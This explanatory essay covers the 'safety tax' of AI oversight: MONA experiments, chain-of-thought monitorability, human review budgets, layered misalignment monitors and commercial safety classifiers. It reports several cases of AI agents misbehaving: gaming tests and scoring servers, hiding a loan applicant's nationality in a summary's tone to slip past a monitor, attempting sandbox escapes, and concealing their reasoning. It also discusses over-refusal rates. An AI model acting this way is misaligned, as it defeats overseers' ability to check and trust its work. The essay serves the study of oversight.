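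In the first test environment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program in one step and the program itself in the next. A judge graded the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program earned a reward for passing them. In an invented example, easy and thorough tests might both earn 1 in the first step, while the program earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. MONA evaluates the tests on the first reward alone, which is the same for both kinds, so it does not favour easy ones. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a set of good tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

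In the second environment, the agent first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed only the nationality.

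The third was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead began to fail at the task, while one that looked a few steps ahead could still do it without cheating.

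In the coding and loan tasks, the reward that MONA gave up was reward the ordinary agent had earned by cheating. MONA would lose real performance where a plan is good but no overseer could recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find it. The researchers do not quantify this loss, and they advise against using MONA on current systems, whose dangers they consider limited. MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests.

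One MONA experiment bears on the automatic labels described above. Instead of asking an overseer for a forecast, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's result as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. So MONA can't use the cheapest way to label steps, and its approval has to come from somebody's judgement of the plan.

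The overseer's judgement could be very expensive to produce. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, tournaments and whole research projects as possible sources of approval, if the developer does the work offline. A lab that trains an agent for its own alignment research might find that worthwhile, but it could also lose more from missing good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. A customer who wants a contract drafted rarely needs a strategy that no lawyer would understand, whereas a research agent may be most valuable for ideas that its overseers wouldn't have had. Having the agent explain an idea before the overseer judges it would save some of the surprising ones, but would also give the agent a reason to become persuasive.

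### The price of readable reasoning

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is useful to overseers only as long as it reflects what the agent is doing. In a March 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model learned to hide its intent when its reasoning was penalised. This gave the company's researchers a reason to leave the chain of thought out of the reward, and they called the performance a developer forgoes by doing so a monitorability tax. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

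Process supervision can conflict with monitoring. If the steps that a developer rewards are the model's written thoughts, it is training the text that monitors read. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this conflict but leaves open the possibility that process supervision will prove worthwhile anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile. A lab could avoid part of the conflict by rewarding each of an agent's actions rather than its thoughts.

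DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the company added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The company accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. But it also rewarded R1 for harmlessness across the whole response, including the reasoning, and that kind of pressure could teach a model not to write down its harmful thoughts.

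Another way to trade compute for monitorability is to use a smaller model and let it think for longer. OpenAI's December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a small model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, though it used more inference compute overall. As an invented example, suppose the large model uses 4 units of compute per word and writes 1,000 words, while the small one uses 1 unit per word and writes 6,000. Compute then rises from 4,000 to 6,000 units, a tax of 50%. If the small model writes twice as fast, the task still takes three times as long, so here too the compute tax becomes a delay. A chatbot's users would notice the delay, but an agent that works overnight on a lab's alignment experiments has more room for it.

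The same paper offers milder measures. A monitor caught more when it spent more compute on reasoning, especially if it could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. At that time, OpenAI's researchers did not find that reinforcement learning was making models materially harder to monitor.

OpenAI's researchers are less comfortable than they were a year earlier, and expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first. Reinforcement learning and training on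 text from other models could raise the second. If the researchers are right, leaving the reasoning out of the reward will not be enough to keep it informative, and the safety tax will rise, because the other causes are things labs do to improve their models.

Measurements from outside the company support this. The AI Security Institute tests models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing anything down, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified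 content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

So the reasoning is still readable, but it has become less certain to include the important parts. This weakens the case for the smaller model that thinks for longer, which is easier to monitor because it has to write out more of its reasoning. A lab might need to go back to a much weaker model to get the same assurance.

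Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning as well. In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox, a monitor that could not read the reasoning missed 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is for a version of the model without its safeguards, and it excludes the 64% of trials in which the model refused to attempt an escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

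### From mathematics to research

Lightman and colleagues said they didn't know how far their negative tax would extend beyond mathematics. There are good reasons to doubt it extends to research.

In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding good steps and rewarding good answers have nearly the same effect. Uesato and colleagues expect the effects to diverge in other domains, because bad behaviour there can improve a result. For example, an assistant can raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, and a research agent can get a more impressive finding by running an analysis ten ways and reporting only the best one. A developer that forbids such selective reporting will see fewer impressive findings, which looks like a performance tax even when the missing findings were false.

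The labellers in both experiments also had help that no research overseer has. Lightman's had the correct final answer, and Uesato's had a full reference solution. Even so, Uesato's team discarded about 20% of its labels on grade-school maths problems because annotators disagreed too much or a problem was ambiguous.

Solutions in Lightman's dataset had about 11 labelled steps on average. A research agent may take thousands, and a score that multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct soon becomes meaningless. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a trajectory of 5,000 steps would have a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. Researchers make mistakes and correct them, so a trajectory only needs to be free of uncorrected errors that affect the conclusion.

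The deepest difficulty is that it can take weeks to learn whether a step was good. Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive, and in the first week it removes all the conversations in which the model refused to answer. That might be sensible cleaning, or it might discard the cases in which the deception occurred, and perhaps nobody can tell which until another team fails to reproduce the result five weeks later. If the developer waits until then to reward the step, the training signal arrives five weeks late, and the agent has an incentive to make choices that look good at the end. The final result is also an unreliable measure of the agent's work, because a well-designed experiment may find nothing and a careless one may succeed by chance.

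If the developer rewards the step immediately, as MONA requires, somebody has to judge it on its merits in the first week. A program can do much of this for code and routine calculations. Judging the choice of data takes a person who understands the experiment, and that person may need hours, whereas a labeller could judge a step in a mathematics solution by reading one line.

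## How far does a budget of human supervision time go?

A lab that wants to run twice as many research agents can buy or rent more chips, but it can't easily double the number of people who can tell whether an alignment experiment was sound. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the field is young and has few experts who can give feedback on the work.

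A supervision-time budget is the number of hours that qualified people have for checking AI work in a given period. It limits how much of the work they can check:

share checked = reviewer hours ÷ (trajectories × hours per check)

If the reviewers judge every step, the time for one check is:

hours per check = steps × time per step

Suppose five reviewers each have 30 hours a week, and the lab's agents produce 1,000 trajectories a week. If a trajectory takes half an hour to check, the reviewers can cover 30% of them. If they instead spend one minute on each of 200 steps, a trajectory takes more than three hours and they can cover only 4.5%. If the lab doubles its compute and runs twice as many agents, both shares halve.

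A performance tax can increase the share of an agent's trajectories that humans can review. With a fixed amount of compute, an agent that needs ten times as much compute per trajectory produces a tenth as many, so the same reviewers can check ten times the share. Leike converts lost performance into compute and counts all the missing output as a loss. The loss is smaller for a lab that is short of reviewers, because nobody would have had time to check the extra work.

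### Twenty million trajectories

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of a session, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and the more serious cases go to people within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were tests in which staff deliberately provoked the agent. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

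The estimates in hours assume that "tens of millions" means 20 million, that a person needs ten minutes to read a trajectory and an hour to investigate an alert, and that a full-time reviewer works 800 hours in five months. For step-by-step checking, they assume that a trajectory has 100 steps and that each step takes a minute to check. All the inputs except the 1,000 alerts are assumptions.

| What people check | Cases | Time per case | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
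|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of every trajectory | 20 million | 100 minutes | 33 million | 42,000 |
| Every trajectory, read once | 20 million | 10 minutes | 3.3 million | 4,200 |
| One trajectory in 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 3,300 | 4 |
| Moderate-severity alerts | 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 | 1 to 2 |

A team of ten could read about 0.24% of the trajectories. At $100 an hour, reading all of them would cost roughly $330 million, which a company that spends billions a quarter on compute could probably afford. Hiring enough reviewers would be harder. Thousands of programmers could review ordinary code, if the lab trusted them with its secrets, but there may not be 4,200 people qualified to review alignment research.

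The last row understates the staff time the alerts require. If people have to respond within 30 minutes, somebody must be on duty at all hours. That takes about 3,650 hours over five months, or four to five full-time staff, who would spend most of their time waiting.

The number of alerts also depends on how serious a problem must be before a person looks at it. In Anthropic's experiment with agents that looked for remedies to ten kinds of alignment failure, a monitor read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). At that rate, 20 million trajectories would produce about 490,000 alerts, which would take 490,000 hours to investigate at an hour each. Ordinary coding work probably involves less cheating, because Anthropic's agents were trying to raise a score, which makes cheating more likely. Even so, a lab that wants people to investigate every shortcut needs a far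 larger budget than one watching only for sabotage.

### When machines choose what people see

A monitor saves so much time because people no longer review the work it passes, but this also means that nobody examines the problems it misses. OpenAI offers some evidence that its monitor misses little. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have escaped notice. This is an easy test, though, because employees report behaviour they notice, and a monitor that reads everything should catch that too. Employees and the monitor would both miss an agent that hid its tracks well.

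The monitor may also be the same model as the agent it watches. It could then share the agent's blind spots or, if the model were scheming, deliberately hide the agent's misbehavior. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors, including older models, on each trajectory, although a weaker model may miss more.

Reviewers who see only alerts can't tell how often agents cut corners in ways too minor to trigger one, or whether the habit is spreading. In research, they also miss honest scientific mistakes, such as choosing the wrong statistical test, because a monitor for misbehaviour isn't designed to catch them.

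By October 2026, OpenAI had added more stages between the agents and the reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it works
- a model that reviews the work
- an agent that investigates
- a further automated investigation

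An arrangement like this can run the check that uses the least compute on everything and save the more demanding ones for cases that remain suspicious. In an invented example, the probes might forward 1% of 20 million trajectories, or 200,000. The reviewing model might forward 5% of those, or 10,000. The investigating agent might then forward 2,000, and the last layer 1,000. People would still receive 1,000 cases, but with much of the evidence already gathered, so an hour's investigation might shrink to 20 minutes.

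The drawback is that a problem reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. If each of the four layers passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, people see only about 66% of them. Adding a layer to save reviewers' time therefore loses some of the cases they most need to see, unless later layers can bring back work that an earlier one cleared.

OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can measure how well the layers catch tricks the testers have thought of. To find other tricks, somebody has to review work that nothing flagged, preferably chosen at random so that the monitors don't influence the selection.

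A modest random sample is enough to detect common problems. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged trajectories and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contain a serious problem that they would recognise. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours. But among 20 million trajectories, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 20,000 with a serious problem. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have to read 300,000 trajectories, which would take 50,000 hours. Random sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often agents cut corners, but it is unlikely to find a single act of sabotage.

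A lab can also draw on the time of the agents' users. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely. The user already knows the task, which should shorten the check, but may be impatient to continue.

### Can a lab pick out the dangerous actions in advance?

Another way to save human time is to decide beforehand which actions people should review. Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of an AI system's actions adds only about 10% to the total cost, as explained in an earlier section, and the same reasoning applies to hours. If 20,000 of 20 million actions are critical and people spend five hours on each, the reviews take 100,000 hours, or five months of work for 125 reviewers, a number that a large lab could hire.

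All this depends on finding the right 0.1% of actions. Suppose a program sorts the actions as they arrive, recognising 90% of the critical ones but wrongly marking 1% of the harmless ones as critical. Out of 20 million actions, it marks 18,000 critical ones and 199,800 harmless ones, or about 1.1% of the total. The 100x cost then adds 109% instead of 10%, mostly because there are so many harmless actions that even a 1% error rate marks a large number of them. Another 2,000 critical actions still go through without extra checks. To keep the added cost near 20%, the program would have to wrongly mark only 1 in 1,000 harmless actions.

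A lab could instead let its staff choose when to pay 100 times as much for a more reliable agent. Teams would probably do so for the jobs in which a failure would hurt them most, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. A team cleaning training data may see no reason to pay extra, even if a mistake would affect every later model.

The more promising approach is to arrange the work so that dangerous actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already handle money this way. A few trusted employees can make payments from the company's account, and everybody else has to send them a request. An AI lab could make its agents ask permission before they start a large training run, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or change the code that scores other models. The lab then doesn't have to predict which of 20 million actions will be critical, because the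 agents can't take the critical ones without permission.

This works for actions that are harmful in themselves, but less well for research, where the harm often comes from a false conclusion. The agent in the earlier example needed no special permission to remove all the conversations in which a model refused to answer. The danger arises weeks later, when the lab relies on the result to decide that a training method makes models honest. The lab could have people check every finding that will affect such a decision, and there would be far fewer findings to check than actions. But to check a finding properly, a reviewer has to go back through the trajectory that produced it and through any earlier findings it relies on, so five hours might not be nearly enough.

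### Research that is hard to judge

The formula treats the time per check as fixed, but that time varies widely with the kind of work. Carlsmith's account of evaluation helps explain why. Some tasks have a numerical measure of quality, such as a program's speed, and take hardly any human time to check. Ordinary empirical science takes more time, but people have a good record of judging it. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is of this kind, and is therefore optimistic about automating it.

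Other alignment research is conceptual, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. Suppose one agent reports that a probe detects 95% of a model's lies. Another team can repeat the experiment on a new model within days. Then suppose a second agent argues that a model which passes this test would also be honest if it had the chance to take control of the lab's computers. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so reviewers have to judge the argument. Ten of them could spend a week on it and still disagree, as human researchers already do about which existing alignment work is valuable. The formula assumes that a reviewer who spends the required hours reaches an answer, which may not be true of conceptual research.

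An obvious objection is that researchers judge their colleagues' papers all the time, so they should be able to judge equally good papers by AI systems. And anyone who believes people could solve alignment without AI must also believe people could recognise a solution.

Carlsmith's reply depends on a distinction between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. When deciding whether to trust a textbook on string theory, most people consider who wrote it as well as what it says. Similarly, a researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to do sound research, not just to please the reader. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI system, so a reviewer has to rely more on the paper itself.

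Reviewers need more supervision time for work they trust less. A reviewer might spend one hour on a trusted colleague's experiment and ten on an identical one by an agent that may have cherry-picked the results. Good evidence about how an agent does its work, such as a reliable monitor or readable reasoning, therefore saves expert time on everything the agent produces. If the agent might be sabotaging its research on purpose, reviewers would need still more time. Carlsmith treats sabotage separately because the agent's work is difficult to check even without it.

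Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using much of it to improve evaluation methods, including those for detecting scheming. Better methods could then make it safer to automate conceptual research. Carlsmith also takes some comfort in capability research and other sciences having evaluation problems too, since companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions could arrive too late to help with alignment.

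Carlsmith suggests that the agents could in principle keep working while people evaluate their output and step in only when they find a problem. The research then doesn't have to wait for review, but the review still takes as many hours. If agents produce 100 findings a week and reviewers can check 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks it contains 600 findings, which would take 15 weeks to check. A lab that allows such a backlog is in effect trusting the agents, even though the newest findings may rest on a mistake in the oldest.

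### What automated researchers needed from people

Anthropic's experiments give some idea of how much human time a project needs when it does have a number that goes up. In the project by Wen and colleagues on training a strong model with a weak supervisor, each of the nine agents worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could share findings and code with the others. The agents never received the correct answers to the test. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score:

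performance gap recovered = (student's result − weak supervisor's result) ÷ (best result − weak supervisor's result)

Here the "student" is the strong model, and the best result is the accuracy it reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the best result is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at about $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours, against the agents' 800. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

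The agents' methods did less well outside the original task, which was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of getting the model's preferences was to blame, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

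The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program and read off the result.
- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest version and built on it.
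- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left all the others alone and looked at whether the score went up.

The researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

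Even so, Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is encouraging for automated alignment research, but it leaves out the substantial work of preparing the tests, such as removing patterns that would give away the answers. That work is done once per test, so the time it adds to each experiment depends on how often the test is reused. If it took 400 hours, it would add 2.4 minutes per experiment over 10,000 experiments, but 20 hours per experiment over only 20.

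Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. They also expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents learn only from outcomes, so checking may take more human time than it does now. They suggest training agents to make their work legible.

Anthropic automated more of the checking in its follow-up experiment on ten alignment failures. One agent read every proposed method before it ran, to enforce the rules. The researchers also hid some tests from the agents throughout, which made it harder to succeed by tuning a method to the test. The methods still worked on the hidden tests, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for six human researchers who made one attempt each.

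In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

Two weaknesses remain, and both would take human time to fix. Some alignment failures are so rare or new that no benchmark measures them, so someone has to notice them and build one. Also, the monitor that found cheating in 39 transcripts was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

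Outside evaluators also find they can't simply accept an automatic score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on its software tasks, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

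Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Its score is 70% if the evaluators accept every pass, 50% if they count the cheats as failures, and 62.5% if they leave those tasks out. Before they can choose between these figures, someone has to identify the 20 cheats, and a monitor can help with that only as far as people have reason to trust it.

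## What do safeguards cost in commercial products?

Inside a lab, the people who decide how much checking an agent gets also live with the results, whereas a product's customers live with the developer's decisions and can leave. Customers notice higher prices, slower answers, refusals of harmless requests, answers from a weaker model, and rules about who may use the product. They don't notice the salaries of safeguards staff or computing costs that the developer doesn't pass on. A developer can often choose between effects that customers notice and expenses that they don't. For example, spending three more months improving a filter means paying more wages and making customers wait, while releasing the model with a crude filter gets it to them sooner but causes more wrongful refusals.

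### What Anthropic's first classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the safety tax of its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", which is a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

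*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that prioritized robustness but refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. The team then switched to a smaller classifier model, described many more harmless topics in the constitution and adjusted the thresholds. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also raised inference costs by an estimated 23.7%, based on the cost of processing sampled customer queries and assuming an efficient implementation.

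The 2025 paper called these costs limited, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said the costs had restricted the system's viability as a product. The 23.7% overhead is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

### Why the cost fell

Much of the later saving came from reusing work the main model had already done. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results, and a high total suggests the exchange is harmful. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some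 21,000 times as many.

In an earlier experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier that added 2% to the compute. The probes themselves added 0.1%, an illustrative figure because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Retraining only the last layer of the main model added an illustrative 4.25% and did slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25%.

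A more expensive classifier can then examine only what the cheap check finds suspicious:

total cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

Suppose that running the stronger classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit. In Anthropic's first two-stage design, a classifier about a third as expensive read everything and passed on roughly 10%:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of that total, so replacing it offered the biggest saving. In the final design, a probe reads everything at almost no cost and passes on about 5.5%:

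0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of the previous cost. The system can also tolerate more false alarms from the first check than from a single classifier, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Newer classifier models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

| Design | Compute overhead (2025 design, rebuilt = 100) | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|
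| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute overhead is relative to the design with the highest overhead in the table. Relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of compute for a model like Claude Opus 4.

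It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Probes and two-stage checks can't explain most of that drop, because the rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of queries, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Retraining, new thresholds and differences in the traffic probably account for most of it. Anthropic measured the final rate in a month-long "shadow" run, in which the system classified real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the normal service.

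Google DeepMind reached a similar result with a filter for cyberattack requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that having an equally capable model read every exchange could double the cost of a service. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe and passing only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products.

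These filters also don't have to make customers wait much longer. A small classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and Anthropic's 2025 system checked answers as they appeared, so users could still read along. A two-stage system adds a delay only for the few exchanges that need a second check.

The developer still has to pay to build and test the safeguards. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties to outside testers of its 2025 prototype, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This spending doesn't rise with every query, so a large company can spread it over more customers than a small competitor can.

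### Wrongful refusals are concentrated

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of how often a particular customer is refused. The improved 2025 classifiers affected 0.38% of ordinary conversations, but Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. A chemistry student could therefore run into the filter more often than someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners.

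One model can refuse far more harmless requests than another and provide only a little more protection. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, tested how three Claude models responded to biological sequences, some harmless and some for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing of either kind.

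### Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for approved organisations. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this was double the price of the company's Opus models. The higher price can't have been a surcharge for Fable's extra safeguards, because Mythos cost the same.

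Fable's safeguards also limited what customers could get from the model. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the others Fable performed as well as Mythos. The switch was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, businesses using the API got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback.

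Even with a 5% average, some customers could lose nearly everything they wanted from Fable. For example, if 40 of 1,000 customers are biologists whose every session triggers a fallback, and nobody else is affected, the average is 4%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The alternative was to delay the model for everybody by weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which helped people with questions about lab results or schoolwork. Fable still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design queries to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

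A fallback leaves the stronger model unchanged for everyone else, but safety training alters the model itself and can weaken answers that have nothing to do with safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that they became safer but worse at reasoning. Reasoning suffered more when the training examples showed a refusal after almost no thought than when they showed the model reasoning its way to a safe answer. The researchers added the safety training after the reasoning training. A developer that mixes the two might lose less, just as OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing some of the original data into the later training.

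Restricted access is a different kind of safety tax, because an organisation that Anthropic hasn't approved can't buy Mythos at any price, and Anthropic forgoes the sale. The company has since created a verification programme that gives life scientists models with more permissive biology safeguards. Researchers have to apply, but once verified they avoid the fallbacks. A small laboratory that can't get approval still bears the full performance tax.

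Fable's safeguards also affected customers who never asked about biology or hacking. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. This mattered to banks, hospitals and other businesses with strict rules about where their data can go. Anthropic applied the policy wherever it offered the model, so these businesses couldn't avoid it by buying through another company's cloud.

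Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After the government gave its approval on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos to some US organisations. It brought Fable back on July 1 with a stricter classifier that interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable's customers lost access for almost three weeks, even though Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed no hacking ability unique to its new models. A company can therefore lose business because a government considers its safeguards too weak, as well as because customers find them too strict.

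### Do markets punish the tax?

Leike's main example of market punishment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Leike notes that its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures and became more widely used. But the products differed in several other ways, so Leike treats this only as a correlation. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which would have attracted users even if its filters had matched OpenAI's.

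Customers complained about Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described its cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, though it accepted Anthropic's right to use them. The Stack reported that the data retention rule had put off business customers. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software checks them for misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the change to these customers' concerns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the system doesn't change API prices, rate limits or the model's behaviour. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention,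 according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic also reversed a decision to hide one set of safeguards. Fable 5 originally gave users worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI and didn't tell them. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower because people can't easily probe what they can't see, and that this had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It called that "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users every switch to the weaker model. Customers may get more false alarms as a result.

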